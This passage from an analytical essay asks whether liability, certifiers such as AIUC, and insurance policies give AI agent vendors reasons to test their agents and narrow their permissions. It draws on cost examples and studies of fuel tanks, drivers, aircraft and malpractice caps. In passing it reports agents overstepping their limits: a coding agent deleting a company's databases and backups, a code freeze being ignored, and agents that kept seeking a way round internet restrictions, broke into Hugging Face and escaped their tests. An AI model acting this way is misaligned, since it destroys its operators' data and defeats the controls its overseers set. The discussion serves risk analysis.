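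Suppose AIUC charges a vendor $60,000 for certification and earns a 15% commission, or $12,000, on the vendor's $80,000 insurance premium. It also gets 20% of the insurer's profit. If AIUC certifies a vendor whose agent is dangerous, the insurer's expected claims will be $100,000 higher than the premium allows for. That reduces AIUC's share of the profit by $20,000, but AIUC gains $72,000 in fees and commission, so it comes out $52,000 ahead. If it had to pay the extra $100,000 itself, it would lose $28,000 by certifying the agent, so it would refuse.

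The profit share also gives AIUC no further incentive to prevent larger losses once the insurer's profit is gone. After a disaster, AIUC might earn nothing for the year, but under an ordinary profit-sharing deal it wouldn't have to help pay the claims. A $50 million loss would reduce its commission no more than a loss just large enough to wipe out the insurer's profit. The same problem arises with a company that can't pay the damages it owes. AIUC's commission also doesn't depend on what happens to vendors that buy the certificate without the insurance.

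Kvist's better answer is that after large losses, insurers would stop working with AIUC and it would go out of business. AIUC would then lose all its future income, which is much more than one year's commission. This threat works best for frequent failures, which would show up in claims within a year or two. If failures are rare and very expensive, a lenient certifier could do well for years before anyone noticed.

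So AIUC probably has more to lose from a bad certificate than a credit rating agency had from a bad rating, but much less than an insurer that pays the claims. Kvist's own favourite precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products. Insurers who had to pay for electrical fires founded it in 1894. Armilla is in a similar position to AIUC, since Lloyd's' *Armilla AI* also describes it as a managing general agent.

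The insurers behind these policies could deal with much of the problem by hiring a different firm to retest a random sample of certified agents, using attacks that neither AIUC nor the vendor had seen. The insurers would learn how far to trust the certificates they use to set prices, and AIUC would know that its work might be checked before any claims came in.

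## Whether liability and insurance reward narrower permissions

An insurer can check a refund agent's settings to see whether the agent can pay out more than $500 without a person's approval, and can later check the payment log to see whether anyone changed those settings. Because this doesn't require thousands of tests, narrower permissions should be easier to reward than better evaluations. Narrower permissions mostly limit how much a failure can cost, while better evaluations mostly make failures less frequent, because the vendor finds and fixes weaknesses.

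In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production databases of PocketOS, a software company. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* reports that the deletion took nine seconds and also destroyed the backups, leaving PocketOS with a three-month-old copy. The agent had used an access token (a digital key) with too many permissions. If the token hadn't allowed deletion, the same mistake would have produced an error message. Backups that the agent couldn't reach would also have limited the damage. Insurance Business' *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance* reports that specialists increasingly see restoring systems quickly as critical to the size of a loss.

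A spending limit doesn't improve the agent's decisions. In *An AI Agent Can Pass Every Check And Still Make A Payment* (Hinton, 2026), an executive at Shufti, which sells identity checks for agents, imagines an agent that may make payments of up to $5,000. It sends $4,000 that the account's owner never meant to pay. The payment passes every check and the owner loses the money, but the limit would have blocked a $40,000 payment. An agent that can repeat the mistake also needs a limit on its total spending.

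An evaluation leaves the agent as useful as before, but an approval step delays customers and takes up staff time for as long as it is in place.

### What an approval step is worth

Suppose there is again a 4% chance each year that thieves trick the refund agent into sending them $5 million in false refunds, for an expected loss of $200,000 a year. The vendor runs the refund service for a large shop and has to repay any missing money. It could have its staff approve every refund above $500. With about 30,000 such refunds a year and $3 of staff time for each, this would cost $90,000 a year. Thieves could still collect perhaps 2,000 refunds of $500 each before anyone noticed, so the worst loss would be $1 million.

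The expected loss falls to $40,000. A vendor that bears the whole loss saves $160,000 and ends up $70,000 a year better off. But if its contract caps its liability at $1 million, the vendor saves nothing, because it pays $1 million after a theft with or without the approval step.

The table compares the approval step with the $60,000 evaluation from the earlier examples, which cuts the yearly chance of a theft from 4% to 2.5%.

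| What the vendor pays after a $5 million theft | Yearly saving from the evaluation | Yearly saving from the approval step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | $75,000: buys it | $160,000: buys it |
| $2 million, which is all it has | $30,000: doesn't | $40,000: doesn't |
| $1 million, under a contract cap | $15,000: doesn't | Nothing: doesn't |
| A $250,000 deductible, with a flat premium | $3,750: doesn't | Nothing: doesn't |

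A liability cap reduces the reward for preventing thefts and can remove the reward for making them smaller. The approval step would pay for itself only if the vendor were liable for at least $3.25 million.

A vendor whose liability is capped may still adopt a limit on refunds if the limit is tighter and cheaper. Suppose the vendor sets the software to stop all refunds once the day's total looks abnormal, which would halt the thieves at $200,000. If the delays to genuine refunds cost $20,000 a year, even the vendor with the $1 million cap would adopt the limit, because it would save $32,000.

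### Who pays for the approvals

In practice, the shop's own staff would probably approve the refunds. If the vendor still has to repay any theft, the shop spends $90,000 a year and the vendor gets the $160,000 benefit. The shop has no financial reason to approve refunds itself unless the vendor lowers its fee by more than $90,000 or makes approvals a condition of the contract. A vendor with a few large customers could negotiate such a deal. One with thousands of small customers would have to make approval a default setting, which it may be reluctant to do if it advertises how much work the agent saves.

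The usual contract caps can encourage the deployer to limit what the agent does, even when they discourage the vendor from testing it. If the vendor owes the shop no more than a year's fees, the shop bears almost all of a $5 million theft. The shop also controls the approvals, so it gets the full $160,000 benefit for its $90,000.

This works only when the deployer's own money is at risk. If the agent leaks shoppers' bank details and the shoppers can't win compensation, neither company gains financially from a limit that would have protected them.

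### Questions, discounts and lower payouts

Insurers are starting to ask about permissions. Insurance Business reports that the analytics company CyberCube lists permissions first among three things insurers are watching in AI agents. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script*, a commentary for insurers, recommends asking at every renewal what stops an agent from reaching data outside its task, what the insured company has forbidden it to do, and who is accountable for it. PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI’s Hidden Ceiling?* predicts that cover and premiums may come to depend on permission controls and approval thresholds.

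The idea that liability and insurance reward narrower permissions is still mostly a prediction. An interviewee in IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* says insurers consider access controls, but he calls the role of AI governance in their decisions "directional rather than formalized". *The AI governance gap*, from the insurer Resilience, reports that the top concern among a webinar audience it polled was the lack of consistent standards for judging AI risk.

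Insurers also can't reuse their cyber checklists unchanged. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Erin Kenneally, who runs a company that sells evidence about AI risks to underwriters, examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents and found no applicable standard cyber control in 329 of them. Multi-factor authentication, for example, verifies who logged in, so it can't establish whether a payment by an authorized agent was within the agent's authority. Kenneally's company would benefit if insurers believed that standard cyber controls were inadequate for AI, but the point seems right. Her count includes biased and harmful output, so it doesn't show how many of the losses narrower permissions would have prevented.

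An insurer could reward narrower permissions with a discount. The refund vendor, with its $250,000 deductible, pays a flat premium of $190,000 a year. The approval step would save the insurer $160,000 in expected claims, so the insurer could afford a large discount. But the vendor would need more than $90,000 off, or about 47%, to add the step. Discounts reach at most 25% in cyber insurance and 40% in nuclear insurance, so neither would be enough. The vendor needed only about 30% off to run the evaluation, although the evaluation prevents less than half as much harm.

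Insurers can also set a lower maximum payout, called a sublimit, for AI losses within a larger policy. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a policy with a $5 million limit that pays only $500,000 for an AI claim. With this policy, the refund vendor would pay $4.5 million of a $5 million theft itself. The approval step would reduce the theft to $1 million and the vendor's share to $500,000. The vendor would save 4% of $4 million, or the full $160,000, so it would introduce approvals even if the insurer never inspected its system.

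But a sublimit creates this incentive by withdrawing insurance, so it has the same weaknesses as an AI exclusion. A vendor with only $2 million would still skip the approvals because doing so would save it $60,000, and a theft would leave the shop $2.5 million short.

An insurer could instead make the approval step a condition of the full $5 million of cover. This would reward the careful vendor with insurance it wants, but the insurer would need to know that the step exists. CSIS observes that cyber insurers never developed a way to verify what customers claim about their controls.

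### Travelers and the missing control

International Control Services (ICS), an Illinois electronics manufacturer, shows what can happen when a promised control is absent. In March 2022 its head signed a statement for the insurer Travelers about the company's use of multi-factor authentication. According to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022), the application said ICS required it for administrative or privileged access. Travelers sold ICS a policy that began in April, for $1 million according to the law firm Reed Smith (2022).

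Ransomware hit ICS in May. Travelers investigated and said ICS used multi-factor authentication only on its firewall, not on its server or anything else. Travelers went to court in July to have the policy cancelled, and ICS agreed by the end of August. Insurance Journal (2022) reports that the two companies asked the court to declare the policy void from its first day, with no cover for any past or future claim by anyone.

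The case is a warning to companies that exaggerate their limits on agents. *Travelers v. ICS underscores need to respond carefully*, by the insurance broker Lockton, explains that American insurers can generally cancel a policy over a false answer, even if the mistake was honest. The false answer has to matter to the risk the insurer accepted, but it needn't relate to the claim. Lockton notes that applications also include questions about restrictions on administrative privileges. A wrong answer about what an agent can delete could presumably have the same result. But ICS conceded, so no judge had to decide how accurate an answer must be, and the National Law Review describes the case as limited to its facts.

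The threat of losing cover also may not stop a vendor from skipping approvals. Suppose the refund vendor gets a policy at a price that assumes approvals, then skips them, saving $90,000 a year. If the insurer always discovered this after a theft, the vendor would lose $4.75 million of cover, an expected cost of $190,000, so skipping would lose it money. If the insurer discovered it less than about 47% of the time, skipping would save the vendor money overall. A vendor with only $2 million would come out ahead even if it was certain to be caught, since its expected cost would be $70,000, but the shop would lose most of its money in a theft.

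Travelers could have checked ICS's security before it sold the policy. ICS had disclosed an earlier ransomware attack, in December 2020, and said it had since improved its security. Travelers said the hackers in that attack had used an administrator's username and password, which is the kind of access that multi-factor authentication protects. An insurer could check an AI agent's permissions before selling a policy by asking for read-only access to its settings, which would cost much less than a lawsuit.

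### Cover for agents that exceed their authority

Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* explains that most cyber policies require a security event, such as unauthorized access, but an agent may cause a loss using access its company deliberately gave it. PocketOS is an example of such a loss. The company may then have no cover, which could make it more careful, as an exclusion can. But vague policy wording seems more likely to lead to disputes than to carefully set permissions.

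In August 2026 the insurers MSIG, QBE and Beazley were revising this wording. Reuters found that insurers were mostly clarifying how existing terms apply to AI, rather than adding exclusions. QBE said its cyber policies still cover losses if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. Beazley said that customers want broad cyber policies to include AI risks and that it was developing new cover. Ryan Kratz, an MSIG executive, expected insurers to keep reviewing their wording as AI becomes able to carry out attacks by itself.

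Some executives told Reuters that the industry was also discussing narrower exclusions. One would apply when a single model causes losses at many companies. Another might apply when an agent works as designed but makes an expensive decision, a loss that spending limits and approval steps can contain. None of the changes Reuters describes would make the price or the cover depend on how narrow an agent's permissions are.

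Cowbell, which insures small and medium-sized businesses, has a policy that deals with permissions more directly. From 1 January 2027, it will cover American companies when an AI tool exceeds its authorized scope or acts without a required approval, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). The policy can cover money lost through unapproved actions, AI usage bills that build up because nobody enforced a spending limit, and damages to third parties. Bacudo (2026), in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, describes one of Cowbell's examples, in which an agent misreads approval statuses and pays for cancelled orders without human sign-off. One supplier then goes into liquidation, and some of the money is never recovered.

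Such a policy gives companies a reason to define their agents' authority, because an agent can't exceed its authorized scope if nobody has set one. A company that sets no limits would have to rely on other parts of the policy, such as those covering manipulation or inaccurate output.

The policy gives less reason to enforce the limits. A shop could write in its staff manual that refunds above $500 need approval, never set the software to require it, and make a claim when the agent breaks the rule. Replit's code freeze was also a stated limit that the software didn't enforce. If enforcing approvals costs $90,000 a year and the insurer pays for most of the losses that approvals would have prevented, the shop saves money by not enforcing the rule.

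Whether that happens depends on how Cowbell selects customers and sets their premiums. Bacudo reports that Cowbell rates customers on how they monitor their AI tools, what authority the tools have, and which controls apply. That is the right information to collect. Cowbell's partner Cloudflare already advertises lower premiums on Cowbell's ordinary cyber insurance for customers with good security. But Cowbell doesn't seem to have published the AI policy's prices, maximum payouts or conditions, so it's impossible to tell how much a shop would save by enforcing its limits.

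An insurer could improve the policy by paying in full for unapproved actions only if the company had set its software to require approval and the software failed. The policy would then cover the software failure without covering a company's decision not to enforce the approval requirement.

### Premiums based on an agent's agency

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes that insurers base premiums on three properties that make up a system's agency. Preference rigidity is how consistently the system keeps the same preferences across tasks, independent operation is how far it proceeds without asking for guidance, and goal persistence is how hard it keeps trying when it meets obstacles. Insurers would charge more for highly agentic systems in sensitive fields unless those systems had safety mechanisms.

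To measure these properties, Boddy and Joseph would use probes, simple statistical models trained to estimate a property from the activity inside a language model. They think probes would be harder for a deceptive model to fool than behavioural tests. Operators could also use the results to adjust each property up or down. The idea is at an early stage, and they say it still needs testing on different agents and in different fields.

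Even an accurate score would leave out much of what determines the size of a loss. Two copies of the refund agent could have identical scores even if one could send $500 without approval and the other $50,000. More agency also isn't always worse. Boddy and Joseph suggest that an agent running critical infrastructure might need high persistence to be reliable.

An agency score would be more useful for estimating whether an agent will respect its limits. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, kept looking for a way round the restriction on internet access. An insurer could in principle use the agency score to estimate how likely a limit is to fail, and the agent's permissions to estimate how much damage it could then do.

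Probes are hard to use in practice because they need access to the model's internal activity, which a shop or small vendor that rents a commercial model normally can't see. The model developer would have to take the measurements and repeat them whenever the model changed. Boddy and Joseph also cite a paper by Cihon and colleagues on measuring autonomy by inspecting an agent's code, an approach that might suit insurers better. Cowbell's autonomy rating is already closer to permissions than the probes are, because it considers the authority a tool has.

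### Approvals without reading and limits that change

The refund example assumes that staff read what they approve. With 30,000 requests a year, they would review about 120 every working day, almost all of them genuine, and could easily develop automation bias. If they miss the false refunds, the worst loss returns to $5 million, and the company has spent the $90,000 for nothing. The approval step is worth its cost only if staff would stop the thieves at least 56% of the time.

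Permissions are harder to check than they first appear, because the settings and the log look the same whether or not staff read the requests they approve. An insurer could measure how long staff spend on each request. A better check would be to have someone submit fraudulent refund requests as a test and count how many get approved.

Asking for fewer approvals might also help. Suppose only 5,000 refunds a year exceed $2,000. Approving those would cost $15,000 and give staff about 20 requests a day, but the thieves could take $4 million in refunds just below the threshold. With perfectly attentive staff, the $500 threshold is better, since it leaves the vendor $70,000 ahead instead of $25,000. But if the heavier workload means that staff catch the thieves only 60% of the time, the $500 threshold leaves the vendor $6,000 ahead, and the $2,000 threshold is better.

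Staff can also get around a limit, for instance by giving an agent their own login or using an unapproved tool, and the person who fills in the insurance application may not know. *AI Agents Are Getting Phished* (Hinton, 2026) describes a survey of 501 American IT and security managers, which found that security teams lead the approval of AI agents at only 6% of the companies that use them. Agents can reach the email inbox at about half of those companies. IRONSCALES, which sells email security, paid for the survey. The survey doesn't measure how often staff break the rules, but it suggests that the people who best understand an agent's access often don't decide on it.

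A vendor can also change an agent's permissions partway through an insurance policy, which usually lasts a year. Travelers argued that ICS's answer was false when ICS gave it, but a vendor that truthfully reports a $500 threshold in January and raises it to $2,000 in March hasn't lied on its application. The insurer would need a separate clause requiring the vendor to keep the threshold or report the change. Without one, the premium would stay the same until renewal while the insurer's expected claims rose from $30,000 a year to $150,000, even with attentive staff.

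Insurers could deal with this by checking permissions continuously. *Cowbell Wants The Cyber Policy Out Of The Drawer* (Hinton, 2026) describes Risk Advisor, an AI agent that Cowbell launched in October 2026 to give each policyholder a ranked list of ways to reduce its cyber risk. According to Cowbell's *Press Releases*, the agent draws on the company's AI ratings and the customer's connected security tools. So far it only gives advice, which a manager can ignore. If the insurer could also adjust the premium during the year, the vendor would learn in March that the higher threshold adds $120,000 a year to its expected claims, and could compare that with the $75,000 it saves on approvals.

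## What happened in other industries when the cost of accidents moved

Nobody seems to have measured whether companies test their agents more, or restrict them further, when liability or insurance prices change. Economists have measured similar effects for fuel tanks, cars, small aircraft and hospitals, mostly by comparing places where the law changed with places where it didn't. Moving the cost of accidents usually changed people's behaviour, but sometimes the people who responded weren't the ones lawmakers intended to influence, and sometimes people took less care.

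### Michigan's fuel tanks

Most underground fuel tanks are at gas stations, and they leak mainly because steel rusts. The fuel can get into drinking water, so in the late 1980s federal rules began to require tank owners to have at least $1 million of cover for each leak. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) describes how Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds to provide this cover cheaply. In effect, owners paid a flat insurance premium, typically about $100 a year per tank whatever its age or condition, and fuel taxes paid for the rest.

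By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance.

Private insurers charged more for riskier tanks. One large insurer charged $284 a year for a new single-walled tank and $1,380 for a 25-year-old one, so a station with three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 a year by replacing them. Replacement might cost $100,000, but the owner would have to pay that eventually. Yin and colleagues estimate that replacing the tanks a year sooner costs about $2,700, mostly in interest. A privately insured owner would therefore come out about $600 ahead, while an owner covered by the state fund would lose the $2,700 because replacement saved nothing on insurance.

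The prices also affected which tank an owner bought. A double-walled tank that doesn't rust cost up to $3,000 more than a basic one, but it saved more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, in today's money.

Yin and colleagues compared leaks in the three states before and after Michigan's switch, leaving out 1995 itself. The table shows reported leaks per 100 facilities per year.

| State | 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Fall |
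|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (switched to private insurance) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 3.95 |
| Illinois (kept its fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 2.42 |
| Indiana (kept its fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 1.77 |

Leaks fell everywhere because old tanks were going out of use and federal technical standards were getting stricter. But the annual number of leaks per 100 facilities fell by 1.53 more in Michigan than in Illinois, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's original rate. With about 26,000 facilities, Michigan had roughly 400 fewer leaks a year, or 3,200 over eight years. An average clean-up cost $125,000, so the state avoided about $400 million in costs.

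The 3,200 figure is based on the assumption that without the switch, Michigan's rate would have fallen by as many points as Illinois's did. Michigan started with a higher rate, so it may be fairer to assume the same percentage fall. On that assumption, the switch prevented about 2,000 leaks, which is still a large effect.

### What the tank owners did

About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open throughout the period. Leaks at these stations fell from 8.08 to 3.51 per 100 in Michigan and from 6.27 to 3.72 in Illinois. Michigan owners seem to have got rid of old tanks faster, since the number of tanks over 20 years old per station stayed level there but rose by 31% in Illinois.

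The other half came from stations that closed. Michigan didn't lose a larger share of its stations than Illinois, but the ones that closed were more prone to leaks. Private insurance seems to have pushed the riskiest stations out of business, or at least made them close sooner.

If agent vendors responded similarly, some would make their agents safer and others would withdraw the most dangerous ones. Both would reduce harm, but withdrawing an agent doesn't involve better testing.

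### How far to trust the result

The study's main weakness is that only one state switched insurance systems. Yin and colleagues' margins of error allow for mistakes in the records, but not for the chance that Michigan would have diverged from its neighbours anyway. Long-running stations in Michigan had, on average, nearly twice as many tanks over 20 years old as those in Illinois. Federal law required owners to protect old tanks against rust by the end of 1998, which might have cut leaks more in Michigan under any insurance system. When that deadline passed, the number of stations dropped sharply in Illinois but not in Michigan, where most owners had apparently closed or upgraded already. So insurance may have brought forward some improvements that the law would have forced a few years later.

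The study also counts only leaks that someone reported or discovered. Yin and colleagues doubt that Michigan's owners hid more leaks after the switch, because the fine for not reporting one was $11,000 a day and inspectors tested the soil whenever an owner removed a tank. But an owner who expects the insurer to refuse a claim has less reason to report a leak. In a survey of Michigan tank owners described by the federal environmental regulator (EPA, 2011), ten said their insurer had paid a claim in full, seven said it had refused completely, and three said it had refused in part. This suggests that the worry about hidden leaks is reasonable, but the evidence is weak because only 62 of the 556 owners and operators replied, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to reply.

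Nine other states closed their funds to new claims between 1996 and 2007. Studying those states would be a much better test, and Yin and colleagues asked for such studies.

Even if the result is right, it doesn't show that premiums alone were responsible. Yin and colleagues collected 1997 prices from three insurers, one of which refused to cover unprotected steel tanks dating from 1975. The EPA read 25 private policies from several states, and 22 excluded losses caused by breaking environmental laws. State funds could often refuse to pay for the same reason, but seldom did. An EPA official told Yin and colleagues that paying for clean-ups was "a higher goal than bringing non-compliers to justice." Michigan's owners therefore faced risk-based premiums, refusals and stricter conditions all at once.

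The comparison supports the idea that cover priced by risk leads to more care than cover at a flat price, as in the refund vendor example. But because it is also between two kinds of insurance, it can't show whether tank owners were more careful than they would have been without insurance, which is what Trout means by a net regulatory effect.

Leaks from storage tanks happened at more than 6% of Michigan's facilities each year and cost $125,000 on average, so it is odd that Trout counts them among the catastrophic kinds of pollution that insurance seems to reduce. The tank study is better evidence that insurers can reduce frequent, moderate losses, the kind Trout expects them to help with least.

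Private insurance also left gaps. One policy for a tank installed in 1961 covered only leaks that began after August 2002. EPA reports that many state agencies worry about having to pay for leaks from old, uninsured tanks whose owners have no money. An insurer that charges by risk, or refuses high-risk customers, may prevent accidents but leave more of the remaining ones uncovered.

### Drivers who let their insurer watch

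Trout's example of monitored drivers who became 30% safer comes from Jin and Vasserman (2021). *Buying Data from Consumers* studied more than a million customers of a large American car insurer between 2012 and 2016. Customers could let the insurer track their driving for a short time in return for a possible discount on later premiums.

The 30% figure compares the volunteers' claims during the tracking with their claims afterwards, according to NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market*. A group that made seven claims while being tracked would make about ten in an equally long period once the tracking ended. So the extra care mostly ended when the monitoring did. An agent vendor could likewise restrict its agent for a quarterly test and loosen the limits the following week, which is a good argument for insurers to check permissions continuously.

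These drivers volunteered for tracking at a single company, and a discount depended on how they drove during a short trial. We can't tell from the study whether they would have stayed careful through years of tracking, or how drivers who refused tracking would have reacted to it.

Jin and Vasserman also found that many drivers were reluctant to sign up for monitoring, so the insurer had to offer large discounts. Their model predicts that if drivers could take their data to another insurer, the company would monitor fewer people, because competitors would share the benefit. Proposals for AI insurers to pool their data could have the same drawback. Pooling claims records is probably fairly safe, but an insurer that has to share the results of expensive agent tests may run fewer of them.

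### When insurance made drivers less careful

Other research on car insurance finds moral hazard. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws in Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) uses data from all 50 American states and the District of Columbia for 1970 to 1998, a period when many states made car insurance compulsory. Many also passed no-fault laws, under which injured drivers claim from their own insurer and have less right to sue whoever caused the crash.

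Cohen and Dehejia found that more auto insurance led to more traffic deaths, and that no-fault laws raised deaths by about 6%. (NBER's *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities*, a summary of the same research, gives about 10% for no-fault limits on liability.) Drivers who expect to pay less for a crash might speed, drink, leave off their seat belts, or drive more. A simple comparison of states would be misleading, because those with few insured drivers may have dangerous roads for unrelated reasons. Cohen and Dehejia therefore used instrumental variables, the method that reversed the result in the Israeli study of security controls.

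The method's main weakness is that it must separate the effects of insurance laws from those of other things states change, such as policing and speed limits. Other researchers disagree about no-fault laws. Trout cites a long 2010 RAND review of the research that found no conclusive evidence that these laws increase accidents. Using data for 1982 to 2006, *On the Road Again* found higher death rates where states raised the minimum amount of cover that drivers must buy. This is a correlation, but it is in the same direction as Cohen and Dehejia's result on insurance.

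This weakens the case for making AI companies buy insurance. Deaths seem to have gone up under compulsory insurance, even though many uninsured drivers presumably couldn't pay for the harm they caused. In theory, compulsory insurance should help most with such people, because they at least have to pay a premium.

The likely difference from Michigan is that car insurers could observe less of what causes accidents. A tank's age and material are easy to check and largely determine whether it leaks. A car insurer in the 1980s knew a driver's age and past crashes but not how fast he drove, so slowing down did little for his premium except by making a crash less likely. Compulsory insurance for AI agents could reduce accidents or increase them, depending on whether the insurer can check the precautions that matter.

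### Aircraft makers and the people who fly

A 1994 law freed American makers of small aircraft from most product liability claims once an aircraft was 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) used this cut-off to study how liability affects accidents. An aircraft changes little between the ages of 17 and 19, but its owner can no longer sue the maker if it crashes.

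Accidents became less likely once the exemption began. Helland and Tabarrok also studied the behavior of pilots and owners directly, and this evidence too suggested that pilots and owners took more care when they couldn't expect compensation from the manufacturer.

The study mostly misses any effect of liability on design, because the maker designed the aircraft 18 years earlier and can do little about it now. Manufacturers that expect to escape liability for old aircraft may build new ones less carefully, and the effect wouldn't show up for years. The study therefore doesn't show that manufacturers' liability makes flying more dangerous overall.

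The deployer of an AI agent is like the pilot, since it controls how people use a product that someone else designed. If the vendor had to pay for every false refund, a shop might stop requiring approvals. As noted earlier, a contractual cap on the vendor's liability can therefore encourage the deployer to limit an agent's permissions, even while it discourages the vendor from testing. But unlike a careless pilot, who risks his own life, a shop whose agent leaks bank details mostly risks other people's money, so reducing the vendor's liability would do much less to make that shop careful.

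### Caps on malpractice damages

Many American states limit how much patients can win for pain and suffering when a doctor injures them. If liability makes doctors and hospitals more careful, these limits should lead to more injuries.

In *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022), Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black compared five states that introduced caps on medical malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005 with states that didn't change their law. Patient safety, measured by a set of avoidable hospital complications, gradually got worse in the states with new caps.

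Michael Frakes and Anupam Jena found no such decline after caps in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (2016). They used a national survey of hospital records, and their measures and the legal changes they studied differed from Zabinski and Black's. It isn't possible to say with much confidence which study is right. Both rely on hospital records that weren't designed to measure carelessness, and Zabinski and Black have only five states with new caps. A slow decline is also easy to miss or to confuse with another trend.

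Frakes and Jena also found that when states changed the standard courts use to decide whether a doctor was negligent, care seemed to improve where the new standard was stricter and didn't seem to get worse where it was looser. So what the law requires of doctors may matter at least as much as how much they pay when they fall short. For AI agents, it would then matter whether a court or an auditor expects a vendor to have run a demanding evaluation, and not just how large the damages are.

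### Which links the studies test

Each study covers part of the five-link chain set out at the start, which runs from tracing the harm to changing someone's behaviour.

| What changed | Who responded | What happened to harm | Links tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan replaced flat-price cover for fuel tanks with private insurance | Tank owners | Reported leaks fell by over 20% of the original rate, relative to Illinois | Cost falls with precautions; owners respond |
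| A car insurer tracked volunteers | Drivers | 30% fewer claims while tracked than afterwards | Cost falls with precautions; drivers respond |
| States made car insurance compulsory | Drivers | More road deaths | Cost reaches the party in control (insurance weakened this) |
| States passed no-fault laws | Drivers | About 6% more road deaths, though other research disagrees | Someone owes for the harm (the laws weakened this) |
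| Makers of small aircraft stopped being liable after 18 years | Pilots and owners | Fewer accidents | Cost reaches a party in control |
| States capped malpractice damages | Doctors and hospitals, perhaps | Worse in one study, no change in another | Someone owes for the harm (caps weakened this) |

None of them tests the first link, tracing harm to its source, because it is usually clear which car crashed or which station leaked. With AI agents, tracing the harm may be difficult.

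### Histories that are weaker evidence

Supporters of insurance often cite cases where accidents fell after insurers got involved. So much else changed at the same time that it's hard to know how much the insurers contributed.

Underwriters Laboratories, the insurers' testing body for electrical products, is probably the most popular example. Buyers came to look for its mark, and the mark very likely prevented fires. But cities were adopting electrical codes at the same time, and manufacturers were learning to make better wires and switches. The laboratory's own effect is hard to measure because there is no otherwise identical country without one to compare with America.

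Anaesthesia is a more interesting case for agents because it involves learning from failures. In 1985 the American Society of Anesthesiologists began its Closed Claims Project, in which doctors reviewed insurers' files on closed malpractice claims. They found that breathing problems were the largest source of serious injuries and that better monitoring could have prevented many of them. Anaesthesia became much safer over the same period, but it is unclear how much the project contributed. New devices for measuring oxygen and carbon dioxide were spreading anyway, and the profession adopted national monitoring standards in 1986, before the project had published most of its findings.

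The project did find a way to learn from claims when lawyers want nothing in writing, which cyber insurers haven't done. Once a claim is over, a frank account of what went wrong is much less dangerous to the company. AI insurers could let outside researchers read their closed files on agent failures, with the companies' names removed. This would cost little, but it wouldn't help if nobody had investigated the cause.

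Injury rates in American factories were roughly a quarter lower in 1945 than in 1926, although they rose again during the Second World War. In those years, workers' compensation laws made most employers pay for injuries regardless of fault, and insurers inspected factories and charged dangerous ones more. Advocates of AI insurance want a similar arrangement. It is hard to tell how much these laws and insurers reduced injuries, because nearly every state had passed such a law by the early 1920s, leaving almost no states without one for comparison, and because machines, jobs and the workforce also changed a great deal during the Depression and the war.

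Other examples are discouraging. Trout cites research that found that insurers covering employers against discrimination claims mostly coach them to avoid being sued and do little to improve the workplace. Similar research found that insurers of company directors often do nothing useful about corporate misconduct. These studies measure harm no better than the encouraging histories do, but they should make us wary of a list that contains only successes.

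### Which conditions agents meet

The tank owners' insurers could see the precautions that mattered and were free to charge by risk. Leaks were common enough to learn from, and the technology was stable. Insurers of AI agents have some of these advantages.

An insurer can check most of an agent's permissions about as easily as a tank insurer could check whether a tank was bare steel, but evaluations are harder to judge. Considering only how easily insurers can check each one, we should expect insurance to do more to limit permissions than to encourage testing.

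Wrong refunds and bad answers probably happen often enough for an insurer to learn which precautions help. Large thefts and break-ins don't, at least among the customers of any one insurer. Michigan's 26,000 facilities would have had about 1,700 leaks a year at the state's original leak rate, and nobody has a comparable record of serious agent failures. Agents have an advantage over some older risks because the damage often shows up quickly. Workers breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s but sued decades later, too late for their employers' premiums to affect the exposure. A company would notice a deleted database the same day, though it may not notice a leak of bank details for months.

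Agents clearly fail the condition of stable technology. Makers of the best fuel tanks gave 30-year warranties against rust, so an owner who bought one knew it would lower the premium for decades. An agent vendor may change its model several times a year, so the insurer can't be sure that last year's evaluation still applies. Permission limits again do better than evaluations, because a $500 limit that the payment software enforces still stops a $5,000 refund after the vendor switches models.

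Insurers of AI agents mostly seem free to base premiums on risk, but competition may keep them from doing so, as it did in early cyber insurance.

Federal law also helped Michigan by requiring every tank owner to have cover. An owner who disliked the price of insuring an old tank could replace it or close the station, but couldn't legally keep operating the tank uninsured. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) argues that this requirement matters most for small firms. Fines don't deter a firm that can go bankrupt, and a regulator can't inspect every tank, but it can easily check whether a firm has insurance. Agent vendors generally face no such requirement. If a vendor gets a high quote because its agent can delete customers' records, it can keep those permissions and go without insurance, unless its customers insist on cover.

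## What AI companies have done so far, and which studies would settle the question

OpenAI and Anthropic have described in unusual detail how they responded after agents escaped from their tests and got into other organisations' computers. Both companies restricted their agents and, after some pauses, tested them harder. Neither has said that liability or insurance was the reason. Most of the changes concern agents inside the companies' own laboratories, so they are little evidence of how the vendor of a refund agent would act.

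### What OpenAI changed

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI quarantined the model mainly responsible. It also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success) on the latest models it planned to release. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes a wider pause on some work in which models could run code or reach the internet. OpenAI wrote in August that the security work had been expensive and delayed its research.

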